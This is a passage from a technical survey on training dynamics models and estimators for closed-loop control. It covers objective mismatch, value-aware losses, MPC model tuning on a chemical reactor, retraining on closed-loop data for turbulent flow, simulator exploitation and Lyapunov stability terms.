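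They also looked for a model that predicted well but led to poor control. They started with a cart model that gave the controller a reward of 176 and changed only the last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward as far as possible, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. In the example they plotted, the planned actions differed noticeably from the original plan at only one moment, but that was enough to make the run fail. Ordinary training doesn't search for such models, but if it produced one, the problem wouldn't show up in the likelihood.

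Limited capacity makes the mismatch more likely. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a small model that predicts camera images may learn the background and neglect a small moving object, because the background fills more pixels and so contributes more to the squared error. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several families of remedies.

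As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues tried giving each training example less weight the farther it was from an expert's path. The cart then needed less data to learn the task. But performance dropped when all the examples were very close to the path, because the model predicted poorly after a small deviation. The method also requires a near-optimal path in advance, which designers often don't have.

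In *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, Pagadala (2026) found a mismatch that arose in ordinary training. Pagadala specified the analysis before simulating the test plants. Each plant is a simulated group of 64 neurons that fire faster under brighter light, and the controller adjusts the light so that the firing rate follows a target. The neurons' sensitivity to light varies from plant to plant, and the controller cannot measure it. A network predicts the next firing rate from the last four rates and light levels, and the controller picks the best of 101 possible light levels.

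Training the network for up to 10,000 passes through the data instead of 900 cut its prediction error from 1.61–1.85 Hz to about 1.4 Hz. But the error in following the target rose from 1.3 to 1.9 Hz at normal sensitivity, and from 2.6 to 4.5 Hz at 1.4 times normal. Pagadala then tried several remedies on 50 new plants, each at nine sensitivities.

| Controller | Mean tracking error (Hz) |
|---|---|
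| Network, up to 10,000 passes | 2.29 |
| Network, up to 900 passes | 1.73 |
| Network, number of passes chosen by closed-loop error | 1.59 |
| Network, retrained with closed-loop data | 1.63 |
| Network with an estimate of the sensitivity as an extra input | 1.36 |
| Linear model that adapts while the loop runs | 1.34 |
| Classical feedback controller with no prediction model | 1.45 |

The best version of the network kept the standard loss and took a running estimate of the sensitivity as an input. A simple formula updates this estimate from recent prediction errors. With this input, longer training improved control at high sensitivity instead of harming it. A designer should therefore look for a missing input before changing the loss.

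Pagadala's explanation is that the plain network's predicted response to light varied too little with the true sensitivity. This cannot be the full explanation, because the response varied even less after 900 passes, when control was better. The extra input also helped less in much noisier plants, where it reduced the tracking error at high sensitivity by only 0.04 Hz, compared with 1.84 Hz in the main test.

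### Identification for control

Control engineers dealt with this problem long before neural networks became common. They call fitting a dynamics model to data "system identification", and from about 1990 many of them worked on "identification for control", which fits the model to suit the controller that will use it. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, explains that an exact model is best for every purpose, but how good an approximate model is depends on its use.

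Gevers illustrates this with a plant whose output y follows dy/dt = −y + u, where u is the input, and a model that leaves out the −y term. Under a constant input of 1, the plant's output settles at 1 while the model's output grows without bound, so the model is a very poor general description of the plant. Gevers then adds a controller that sets u = K(r − y) to bring the output to a target r.

| Gain K | Plant settles at | Model settles at | Plant's time constant | Model's time constant |
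|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99r | r | 0.0099 s | 0.0100 s |
| 0.5 | 0.33r | r | 0.67 s | 2 s |

The model predicts the closed loop almost perfectly when the controller is strong, because the feedback far outweighs the missing term, but it is useless when the controller is weak. *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (2026) gives a related example in which, without control, the plant's state grows while the model's state decays. Planning with this model still yields the best control for the plant if the control problem includes a suitable penalty.

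The right model depends on the controller, but engineers compute the controller from the model, so they alternate between the two. They run the plant with the current controller, refit the model to the new data with a criterion derived from the control objective, compute a new controller and repeat. Gevers warns that these steps are not guaranteed to converge, or even to produce a stable loop. Industry still adopted the approach quickly, partly because engineers could use data from normal operation without switching off the feedback for an experiment.

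### The value-aware loss

A designer can also put the future cost directly into the model's loss. Let V(s) be the expected total cost from state s onwards under the current controller. If s′ is the true next state and ŝ′ the model's prediction, the value-aware loss is

L = ( E_model[V(ŝ′)] − E_plant[V(s′)] )²

An error in the predicted next state adds to the loss only to the extent that it changes the predicted future cost, V. For example, a 20 cm error in a car's predicted sideways position adds little to the loss on an empty road but a lot beside a barrier, where V rises steeply. When the plant and model are deterministic and the error ε is small, the loss is approximately (∇V · ε)², where ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state. This resembles the action-consistency loss, with ∇V in place of the controller's Jacobian. Both losses miss errors in some directions, but this one usually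 misses more because V is a single number.

The loss has a flaw when both the environment and the model's predictions are random. The formula compares two averages, but a recording contains only one actual next state for each example. The usual shortcut draws one next state from the model and squares the difference in V between the two states. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this shortcut can favour a wrong model even when the correct one is available. On average, the shortcut adds the variance of V under the model's predictions to the loss, so training favours models that are too certain.

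The effect can be dangerous when harm is rare. Suppose the next state is an emergency with a future cost of 100 in 10 percent of cases, and a harmless state with a future cost of 0 in the rest. The model predicts an emergency with probability q.

| Predicted probability q | Value-aware loss | Average loss with one sample | Average loss after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
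| 0.1 (correct) | 0 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 2,600 | 1,000 |

With one sample, the model that never predicts an emergency does best. Even the correct model does worse, because its random emergencies rarely coincide with the real ones.

The repair is to draw at least two next states from the model, average their future costs, and subtract an estimate of the variance that sampling adds. With two samples, whose future costs are v₁ and v₂, and an actual next state with future cost v, the repaired loss simplifies to

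(v₁ − v)(v₂ − v)

In the example its average is smallest at q = 0.1, as it should be. The remaining 900 comes from the plant's randomness and does not depend on the model. The repair needs no extra data from the plant, because a designer can sample the model as often as necessary.

Voelcker and colleagues tested the repair on 1,000 small random problems, and it reliably gave the most accurate future values except when the environment was nearly deterministic. Results were mixed on seven harder tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. The humanoids clearly improved when the loss trained both the model and the estimate of V, as in the game-playing program MuZero, but improved less when it trained only the model. The dogs benefited less than the humanoids. Deterministic models gave the best results for the humanoids, and these models do not need the repair because their predictions have no variance.

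Training V with MuZero's loss can also give the wrong values, even with a perfect stochastic model. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the repaired loss for the model and a separate, conventional loss for V.

V must itself be learned, and early estimates are poor. In the humanoid tasks, good performance required an additional loss on the predicted next state, computed in the network's internal representation. The state loss has a similar role when designers train an estimator through a controller. V also depends on the cost and the controller, so a change to either changes what the model should learn.

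### Tuning a model inside MPC

The value-aware loss only approximates the effect of a model error on the closed loop. A designer who has a simulator of the plant can instead run the controller on it and adjust the model's parameters according to the results. Mayfrank and co-workers have developed this approach in several studies of chemical plants. *Task-optimal data-driven surrogate models for eNMPC via differentiable simulation and optimization* (Mayfrank, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) presents a version with four steps.

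1. **Fit the model to data.** A small network turns the measured state x into a longer list of numbers, z, and the model predicts how z changes: zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Buₜ. A matrix C turns z back into a predicted state, x̂ = Cz. Engineers call this a Koopman model. Because it is linear in z, the controller's planning problem is relatively easy to solve.
2. **Make the controller differentiable.** At every step, the controller minimises the predicted electricity cost plus a penalty on slack, the amount by which the plan exceeds the limits. Implicit differentiation gives the change in the chosen action for a small change in the model.
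3. **Run the controller on the simulated plant.** Each step earns a reward equal to the cost saving, multiplied by a weighting factor, minus the squared size of any violation.
4. **Update the model.** Training changes the network and the matrices A, B and C to raise the total reward. Prediction error no longer appears in the objective.

The slack ensures that the optimiser can find a plan even when the predicted state cannot stay within the limits. *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) instead describes using penalties during training and hard limits afterwards. However, hard limits in an optimiser apply to predicted states, so they protect the plant only as far as the model is accurate.

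There are two ways to obtain the gradient for the last step. Standard reinforcement learning, which Fan and colleagues used for their object detector, needs no derivative of the plant. The other way is to differentiate the simulator to find how each action changes later states and rewards. The 2024 method does this over short stretches, because gradients over long runs can become unstable, and uses a second network to estimate the reward beyond each stretch.

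### The reactor over half a year

The test plant is a simulated stirred-tank reactor with two state variables, product concentration and temperature. Every hour, the controller sets the production rate and the coolant flow. Cooling uses electricity, so the controller can save money by cooling more when power is cheap. A storage tank that holds six hours of normal production lets the controller vary the production rate, and the controller receives electricity prices for the next nine hours. The concentration must stay within 10 percent of its normal value and the temperature within 20 percent.

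The model has only about 200 adjustable parameters, so it can't match the reactor exactly. Training used Austrian electricity prices from 2015 to early 2018, and the test period ran from late March to the end of September 2018. Costs are relative to the cost of steady production at the same prices.

| Training of the model | Relative cost | Steps with a violation | Average size of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
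| Fitted to data only | 0.88 | 19.88% | 5.1% of the allowed range |
| Then standard reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 17.57% | 1.3% of the allowed range |
| Then training with simulator gradients | 0.90 | 0% | none |

With the fitted model, the controller broke a limit in about 900 of some 4,500 hours. Training with simulator gradients removed these violations and reduced the saving from 12 to 10 percent. Some of the original saving may have come from running the reactor outside its limits.

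Standard reinforcement learning made the violations smaller but hardly less frequent. The squared penalty may partly explain this, because it penalizes a violation of 1.3 percent of the range only about a fifteenth as much as one of 5.1 percent. But training with simulator gradients used the same penalty, so the quality of the gradients probably mattered more. Mayfrank and colleagues computed 100 gradients with each method for the same controller and measured how closely the gradients from each method agreed in direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.94 with simulator gradients and 0.22 with standard reinforcement learning. They mostly used default settings for both methods, so careful tuning might narrow the difference.

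The zero comes from a single controller, because Mayfrank and colleagues tested only the one with the highest training reward among ten runs for each training method. All ten runs with simulator gradients improved fairly evenly, so this choice probably matters less there than for standard reinforcement learning, where some runs brought no improvement. The test used new prices but the same simulated reactor as the training, so it can't show how the controller would cope with a real reactor that differs from the simulator. Mayfrank and colleagues also say that perfect adherence to limits cannot be expected in general.

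*End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Mayfrank, Mitsos and Dahmen, 2023), an earlier study of the reactor, shows how much the penalty matters. It used standard reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for any violation, however small. Violations fell from 8.84 to 0.22 percent of steps, but the relative cost rose from 0.90 to 0.94. A neural network that chose actions directly, without a dynamics model, had nearly as few violations (0.24 percent) at a lower cost (0.91).

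The fitted model, which is the conventional baseline, had a violation rate of 8.84 percent in the earlier study and 19.88 percent in the later one. Both studies tested the same kind of model over the same half year, though with somewhat different temperature limits. The baseline is evidently sensitive to such details, so the size of the improvement over it is uncertain.

### A larger plant

In *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for eNMPC of an Air Separation Unit*, Mayfrank, Dernek and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a simulated plant that extracts nitrogen from air. The simulator has 119 state variables that change over time and 2,327 further variables, but the Koopman model receives only four measurements. With the fitted model, the controller saved 1 percent of the electricity cost and violated limits slightly in 16.3 percent of steps. After the model was tuned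 by reinforcement learning without simulator gradients, the controller saved 2 percent and violated no limits.

The evidence is more limited than for the reactor. The test lasted three simulated days, or 288 steps, so 16.3 percent is about 47 steps. Only three of the five training runs improved substantially, and the test used the best one. Training failed at first, probably because the gradients were poor whenever a limit switched between active and inactive. Mayfrank and colleagues then replaced the limits in the planning problem with smooth penalties that began slightly inside the allowed range. Starting the penalties early makes a controller more cautious even without tuning the model, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

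They also warn that tuning could fit the model to the simulator's own errors, which a test in the same simulator cannot reveal.

### A safety margin as the simpler alternative

A test in the 2023 reactor study may help explain how tuning reduces violations. Mayfrank and colleagues collected 100,000 reactor states, about 8 percent of them outside the limits. They used the model to encode and decode each state, without predicting forward in time, and checked whether the result was inside or outside the limits.

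| Model | States outside the limits that stayed outside | States inside the limits that stayed inside | Mean squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 84.4% | 99.5% | 0.000032 |
| Tuned | 98.0% | 94.7% | 0.00035 |

The tuned model missed far fewer violations but wrongly predicted violations in about ten times as many safe states. It had in effect learned a safety margin, which makes the controller more conservative. A designer could also set a margin by hand, giving the controller narrower limits than the real ones. A learned margin may be more efficient because its width can vary between states, but the reactor studies did not compare the two.

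In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) did test margins, on a simulated block of four flats in a cold January week. The controller had to keep each of eight zones between 19 and 24 °C while shifting heating to cheaper hours. They compared ordinary MPC with two neural controllers that replace the optimiser. They fitted and froze the dynamics model before training the first controller, but trained the second together with its model, using a loss that included prediction error, violations and cost.

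| Controller | Violation without margin (°C × hours) | Violation with margin (°C × hours) | Rise in electricity bill due to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | 15.3 | 0.09 | 2.9% |
| Neural controller, model fitted first | 55.4 | 0 | 25.4% |
| Neural controller, trained with the model | 277.1 | 0 | 24.6% |

Without a margin, joint training led to five times the violations of separate training, although the bills differed by only about 1.4 percent. Xu and colleagues chose settings that pushed the controllers towards the limits, and they tested a single week, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a task-aware loss can make a control loop less safe.

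A likely reason is that joint training measured cost and violations on the model's own predictions, whereas the reactor method measured them on the simulated plant. When training can change both the controller and the predictions used to evaluate it, it can lower the loss by making the predictions too optimistic. Xu and colleagues had to prevent one form of this, in which the model could have reduced the cost by predicting negative energy use. A designer should therefore compute the task cost from the plant or a trusted simulator, never from the model being tuned.

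The margins removed nearly all the violations, whichever way the model was trained. Xu and colleagues set them from the model's observed errors, aiming to cover 99 percent of cases, and also derive a probabilistic guarantee. For the jointly trained model, the margin grew from 1.2 °C for the next 15 minutes to 2.4 °C for an hour ahead. This left a band only 0.3 °C wide for the planned temperature at the end of the hour, which helps explain the higher bills. A more accurate model would need smaller margins, so prediction accuracy is still useful when a model is trained for control.

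### What tuning can lose

Tuning the model for control can make it less accurate in other respects, such as reconstruction, where the error rose tenfold. As with a retrained estimator, software that uses the model for another purpose, such as fault detection, should keep using the original version.

A tuned model may also fail when the task changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes the related point that objective mismatch is often tolerable for a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes. The 2023 study tested one kind of change by moving the concentration limits without retraining. The table shows the share of steps with a violation.

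| Limits on the concentration | Fitted model | Tuned model | Neural network without a dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.84% | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| Narrower | 19.53% | 1.73% | 49.20% |
| Wider | 4.41% | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Moved to a higher range | 14.94% | 5.83% | 100% |

The tuned model remained better than the fitted one in every case, because the controller includes the limits explicitly and its optimiser can adjust to new ones. The network without a dynamics model had learned the old limits through its reward and could not adjust. But the tuned model lost much of its advantage when the limits moved to a range that the controller had learned to avoid during training.

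Mayfrank and colleagues did not test their model under a new objective, such as maximising production instead of saving electricity. *Precision at Speed* (2026) describes such a test on an excavator, in which three dynamics models, each learned under a different control objective, were each used with all three objectives. On ordinary targets, the mean error stayed near one centimetre for all nine combinations, and the choice of model made a small difference only for the fastest motion. Each model was learned from data collected under one objective, so the results don't show that a model tuned directly on closed-loop cost would transfer as well.

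A new controller may create the same problem, as in Gevers's example. Even a longer planning horizon can expose errors in predictions the old controller never used. A designer who expects such changes can keep the fitted model and tune a new copy after each one. For the air separation plant, one training run took about two days on a desktop computer.

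## Training on the states that the loop itself visits

A loss is computed only on the examples in the training set, which often come from a recording made while something else was in control, such as a human driver or a controller with access to the true state. When the network's errors then take the closed loop into states that the recording hardly contains, the network has had little training on those states, even if the loss is well designed.

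### A small bias in a linear loop

For example, a plant might follow s′ = 1.2s + u, where s is its deviation from the target and u is the control input. Without control, the deviation grows by 20 percent per step. The controller applies u = −0.7ŝ, where ŝ is the estimate of s, so with perfect estimates the deviation halves at every step. The training data come from a plant controlled this well, and the recorded deviations have a standard deviation of only 5 cm around zero.

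Network A always estimates the plant's position 10 cm too low, so ŝ = s − 0.1. Network B has the same bias at the target but has also learned to respond too weakly to the deviation, so ŝ = 0.2s − 0.1. Their root-mean-square errors on the recording are almost equal, at 0.100 m and 0.108 m, but the two networks behave very differently in the closed loop when it starts from the target.

| Step | Deviation with A | Deviation with B | Size of B's error |
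|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0.10 m |
| 1 | 0.07 m | 0.07 m | 0.16 m |
| 2 | 0.11 m | 0.14 m | 0.22 m |
| 5 | 0.14 m | 0.39 m | 0.42 m |
| 10 | 0.14 m | 0.92 m | 0.84 m |
| 20 | 0.14 m | 2.58 m | 2.16 m |

With A, the bias shifts the plant by 14 cm, and the shift stops growing. With B, the bias moves the plant away from the recorded states, where the error grows and moves the plant even further away. After ten steps, the true deviation is 92 cm, but the estimate is 8 cm.

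B's weak response adds only 0.0016 m² to the mean squared error on the recording, because the recorded deviations are small. On data spread evenly over deviations of up to 1 m, it would add 0.21 m², about 130 times as much, and ordinary training would correct the response. Criticality weights on the original recording would help much less, because it has no examples at 50 or 90 cm to weight.

### An accurate estimator that destabilised a flow

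The same thing happened on a much larger scale in *Offline accuracy is not enough* (Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli, 2026), a study of turbulent flow. Friction between a fluid and a wall wastes energy. A method called opposition control can reduce this friction by blowing or sucking fluid at the wall to oppose the vertical motion a short distance above it. In a detailed simulation of a channel, this cut drag by 22.7 percent when the controller had the true velocity. But practical sensors have to sit in the wall, so a neural network had to estimate the velocity from the friction forces there.

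The network had a memory of recent measurements and was trained on about 5,000 control cycles, recorded while the controller used the true velocity. On held-out data from the same kind of flow, its estimates had a correlation of 0.987 with the true velocity. When the estimates replaced the true velocity in the loop, the correlation fell below 0.5 within about five cycles and reached zero within 15 to 20, and the simulation broke down soon afterwards.

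The instability started at the smallest scales of the estimated velocity. The wall measurements contain little information about these scales, and the network slightly overestimated their energy. These scales contribute almost nothing to the mean squared error, so the open-loop test did not reveal the problem. But the controller imposed the errors on the flow at the wall, and within ten cycles the energy at small scales had grown about a hundredfold. This disturbed the wall measurements, which made the next estimates worse.

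Smoothing the estimates over time did not solve the problem. In a test with simpler linear estimators, it extended the run from about 33 cycles to 66, but the estimates were less accurate throughout. Run length alone is therefore a poor measure of control quality.

Cavallazzi and colleagues then corrected the network's output before it reached the wall. They filtered out the small scales, then rescaled the remaining ones across the channel to match their energy in the training data. The table shows the results over 200 cycles with the original network.

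| Correction of the output | Correlation with the true velocity | Drag reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | −4.3% |
| Filter only | 0.58 | 16.8% |
| Rescaling only | 0.49 | 17.9% |
| Both | 0.85 | 21.6% |

With both corrections, the loop no longer broke down, but drag reduction averaged only 14.6 percent over 1,000 cycles and declined during the run. The flow had settled into a rougher state than the one in the training data.

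The remedy was to retrain the network on that flow. The simulation had recorded the wall measurements and the true velocity during the 1,000 cycles, and these data formed a new training set. A network trained on them achieved an average drag reduction of 21.0 percent, but its performance still drifted downwards. A third network, trained on data from the second network's run, held steady at 19.7 percent, or 87 percent of the reduction achieved with the true velocity. Its steadiness matters more than its slightly lower average, though each figure appears to come from a single run.

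All three networks had the same architecture and minimised the same mean squared error. Only the data and the scaling of the inputs and outputs changed, so the recovery did not come from a new loss. The study did not test other losses. A heavy penalty on small-scale errors might have taught the network to leave out details it could not infer, much as the filter did, but it would not have supplied examples of the rougher flow.

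This kind of retraining resembles dataset aggregation, a method from robot learning that keeps the earlier data and adds each new run to it. Keeping the old data often makes sense because a better network may return the plant to states that the latest run rarely visited. Retraining does not always help much. In Pagadala's neuron experiments, supplying a missing input helped more than retraining.

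For this method to work, the loop must keep running long enough to yield useful data. In the flow study this depended on the output corrections, and on a real vehicle it would depend on a safety driver or a backup controller. The designer also needs the true state for every new example. An experiment with wall sensors alone would lack the true velocity that the training uses as its target, although Cavallazzi and colleagues suggest that their procedure would suit such experiments.

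### Backpropagating through a whole run

Retraining on new runs changes the examples but still treats each one as fixed. If the designer has a differentiable simulator, training can also account for how an error at one step affects later states. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (Deng, 2026) sets out the calculation for a network that chooses actions, and it also applies to an estimator that feeds a frozen controller.

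Let θ stand for the network's parameters and let the simulator compute sₜ₊₁ = h(sₜ, uₜ). The derivative of the task cost J = Σ c(sₜ, uₜ) is

dJ/dθ = Σₜ ( ∂c/∂s · dsₜ/dθ + ∂c/∂u · duₜ/dθ )

and the effect on the state passes from step to step:

dsₜ₊₁/dθ = ∂h/∂s · dsₜ/dθ + ∂h/∂u · duₜ/dθ

The network's parameters affect the action uₜ in two ways. They change the estimate for a given observation, and, through earlier actions, they change the state that produced the observation. Software computes both effects by working backwards from the last cost through the simulator, the controller, the network and the sensor model, but training updates only the network.

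Long runs cause trouble because the gradient calculation multiplies together one derivative per step. In the loop with network B, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.06, so a small change in the bias changes the state by 9 times that amount after ten steps and by about 3,900 times after a hundred. Gradients of this size make training unstable. In a loop that halves every deviation, an error's effect shrinks to less than a millionth within 20 steps, so training gets almost no signal from later costs.

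Contacts also make the gradients noisy. When a robot's foot lands, a difference of a millimetre can determine whether the ground exerts a force on it, so nearly identical runs can have very different derivatives. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) reports that, for a simulated running robot, the spread of the gradients exploded at horizons of only three steps with the exact dynamics, but at 20 steps with a learned model, perhaps because the model smoothed out the contacts.

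Designers can soften the simulated contacts, but the network then learns from inaccurate physics. In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained networks to make a humanoid robot run, jump, fight and dance in a simulator with adjustable contact stiffness, then tested them in a second simulator. The robot fell in all five trials of every motion after training with the softest contacts, but never fell after training with contacts six times as stiff. To make training possible at that stiffness, the researchers simulated ten slightly shifted copies of each hard contact and averaged them, which reduced the noise in the gradients.

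### Short horizons with an estimate of later cost

Designers often limit the growth of gradients as in the reactor training, with short windows and a second network, the critic, that estimates the cost after each window. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) introduced a version of this method. Written as a cost, the training objective for a window of N steps is

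L = Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, uₜ) + γᴺ V(s_N), with t running from 0 to N − 1

Here γ is a discount factor and V is the critic's estimate. Backpropagation passes through N simulator steps and then through V, which supplies the gradient of all later costs. Aditya and colleagues used windows of 32 steps. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) instead ends the window when its algorithm detects a stiff contact.

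The method makes gradients more stable but biased. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation* (2024) warns that a short window can limit the network's ability to anticipate later events. If missing a pedestrian leads to a collision 40 steps later and the window is 32 steps long, the network learns about the collision only through the critic, V. A critic trained on few collisions will underestimate their cost.

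Deng compared the critic with a simpler method that adds the later rewards observed in the run as fixed numbers. Fixed numbers have no gradient, so this method in effect ignores anything beyond the window. It still worked better with very short windows, where training with the critic collapsed. The tests covered four fairly simple tasks with smooth rewards, but they suggest that a bad estimate of later cost can be worse than no estimate.

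### An observer and an MPC solver

Déda and colleagues used closed-loop training for an observer, a network that corrects a model's predictions much as a Kalman filter does. They simulated the flow, the observer and the controller together over multiple steps, but trained only the observer and kept the controller and the models of the flow and sensors frozen. The loss penalized errors in the estimated states and sensor values, as well as large corrections, but included no control cost.

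An untrained observer in the loop could make the estimates diverge exponentially, and in some cases a horizon of 15 steps was enough to cause difficulties. Déda and colleagues therefore began with a shorter horizon and lengthened it every few passes through the data.

Tests of the finished observer ran on the full flow simulation instead of the learned model used in training. In flow past a cylinder, the observer estimated 306 velocities from 14 pressure sensors on the walls. The controller then almost completely suppressed the vortices behind the cylinder, performing nearly as well as it did with the true velocities. With seven sensors, small oscillations remained. In a chaotic wave equation with noisy measurements from 15 sensors, control reduced the oscillations to 9.5 percent of their original size, or 13.9 percent with three sensors. The study has no observer trained outside the loop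 for comparison, so we can't tell how much the closed-loop training contributed.

Training through MPC takes far more computation. A single update on a batch of 64 runs of 50 steps each requires solving 3,200 optimisation problems and computing their derivatives. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that does this work on a graphics processor. On linear test problems, it was up to 15 times as fast as a leading solver for ordinary processors and up to 58 times as fast as an earlier solver for graphics processors.

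One experiment used closed-loop gradients to train a network that sets the cost weights inside MPC. A simulated point mass had to follow a zigzag path, and 500 updates reduced its tracking error from 0.12 m with the untrained network to 0.083 m. The experiment did not compare the trained network with well-chosen fixed weights.

Even when the computation is fast, the gradients jump when a constraint becomes active or inactive. These jumps can force the designer to use small learning rates, and the resulting errors can accumulate over long runs. For a full-sized car on a race track, Bravo-Palacios and colleagues tuned about a dozen controller parameters by Bayesian optimisation, which tries promising settings in simulation and needs no gradients. The car drove 2.44 m/s faster on average than with hand-tuned settings. This is evidence for tuning on closed-loop runs, but the study did not test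 backpropagation through them, and its goal was speed rather than safety.

### When training exploits the simulator

Training on closed-loop runs favours any behaviour that lowers the loss in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. This risk also applies to the reactor result.

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a robotic fish. The paper's simple fluid model computes thrust from tail speed alone. A stroke of 20 degrees once per second and a flutter of 2 degrees ten times per second have the same peak speed, so the model gives them the same thrust. A network with direct control of the motor learned to flutter the tail, although the measurements behind the fluid model covered only 1 to 4 beats per second.

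The fault showed in the frequencies of the tail's motion. In the runs used to fit the fluid model, 92 percent of the power in the tail's velocity lay below 4 Hz, but for the fluttering network only 44 percent did. Maloney and colleagues then limited the stroke's frequency and let the network choose only its shape and rhythm, which raised the share below 4 Hz to 97 percent in simulation. The real fish came within 20 cm of its target in 20 of 30 runs. The flutter would probably fail on the real fish, but they never tested it.

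Learned simulators are especially vulnerable when a controller reaches states outside their training data, because their predictions there can be arbitrary. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking controllers inside neural networks that predict a four-legged robot's motion, then tested them in a conventional physics simulator. During training, the controllers from three rebuilt networks earned rewards of 3.79 to 5.13, while a controller from the published network earned 2.07. In the physics simulator, the controllers from the rebuilt networks fell in every episode, and the one from the published network fell in 10 percent of episodes.

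The rebuilt networks learned from a recording with no falls and predicted falls in at most 0.2 percent of episodes. During training, the failed controllers also reached states and commands about seven times as far from the recorded data as those of a known good controller.

Better short-range predictions did not prevent such failures. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published network on data from the physics simulator. All 18 predicted the simulator's motion better one and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced controllers that failed. Running a trusted controller inside each network was a much better way to tell which ones were usable. However, all 18 came from one original network, and a new project may not have a trusted controller.

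Conventional simulators have faults as well. In an example from *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), a robot places a can in a basket, and the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single physics step although the robot isn't touching it. This fault turned a success into a failure, but a policy could also learn to exploit such jumps during training. Logging every physics step reveals them, and repeating the run with one simulation setting changed shows whether the outcome depends on that setting.

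A designer should therefore be suspicious when the training cost falls but the cost in a second simulator does not, when failures almost disappear, or when the states and actions leave the range that measurements cover. Restricting the actions to that range or improving the simulator where it matters may help. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes a method that looks for regions where a learned simulator is wrong and collects new data there.

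### Changing the loss, the data or both

To help with the choice, one can run the loop in a trusted simulator, record the true states, and compare the network's error on them with its error on the original test data. For network B, the root-mean-square error over the first ten steps is about 0.50 m, compared with 0.11 m on the test data, so it needs new data. For network A, the error is 0.10 m in both cases, so more data from its loop would add little, but an asymmetric loss could at least move the bias to the less harmful side.

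| What the runs show | What to change first |
|---|---|
| Errors are much larger in the loop than on the recording | The data: retrain on the loop's own runs with the same loss |
| Errors are similar in both, but some do far more harm than others | The loss: weight the harmful errors or penalize the harmful direction |
| Retraining has made the errors similar, but harmful ones remain | Both: keep the new data and then change the loss |
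| The loop fails before it produces useful data | The output: filter or limit it, or collect data under a backup controller |
| Harm appears many steps after the error, and the simulator is reliable | The training method: backpropagate through short runs, with an estimate of later cost |

If the designer changes both the loss and the data, it is worth training all four combinations of old and new. Otherwise the designer may credit the loss with an improvement that came from the data, as could have happened in the aircraft experiment of Corso and colleagues.

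## Adding stability and constraint terms, and what they guarantee

Better losses and data make harmful errors rarer, but they don't prove that the loop will stay within its limits. Control theory has conditions that prove this if they hold at every state in a region. Designers can turn these conditions into loss terms, but training checks them only at sampled states. A guarantee therefore requires a further step, such as verifying the trained network or calibrating it on new data.

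### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step of the closed loop:

V(s′) < V(s) for every state s except the target

Suppose this holds throughout a region that contains every state with V below some level c. If the plant starts in one of these states, V decreases at every step and so stays below c. The plant therefore never leaves this set, which makes the set invariant, and it eventually settles at the target. The set is a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the plant reaches its target.

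The corresponding loss term penalizes any failure to decrease:

L = average of max(0, V(s′) − V(s) + δ)

where δ is a small margin. This is a hinge loss, which is zero while the condition holds and rises in proportion to the violation.

For the linear loop in the previous section, a natural choice is V(s) = s². From a deviation of 0.5 m, network A takes the plant to 0.32 m, so V falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Network B takes it to 0.60 m, so V rises to 0.36, and the hinge loss is 0.11 if δ is zero. This term separates the two networks, which had almost the same error on the recording. To compute it, the designer needs a model of the plant and the sensor data the network would receive at 0.5 m, such as a simulated image.

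The Lyapunov function V can itself be a neural network. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained V together with a controller and a state estimator. Their V depends on both the plant's state and the estimation error. They also kept a standard loss on the estimator's prediction of the next state, because training could easily diverge without it.

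A Lyapunov loss also needs a term that rewards a large region. Without one, training can satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. The choice of training states also affects the region's size. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) sample states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, because using only outside states can make the region collapse and using only inside states gives no signal to enlarge it.

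### A barrier function in numbers

A barrier function h describes a limit instead of a target. It is positive where the plant is safe and negative where it is not. The usual condition restricts how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

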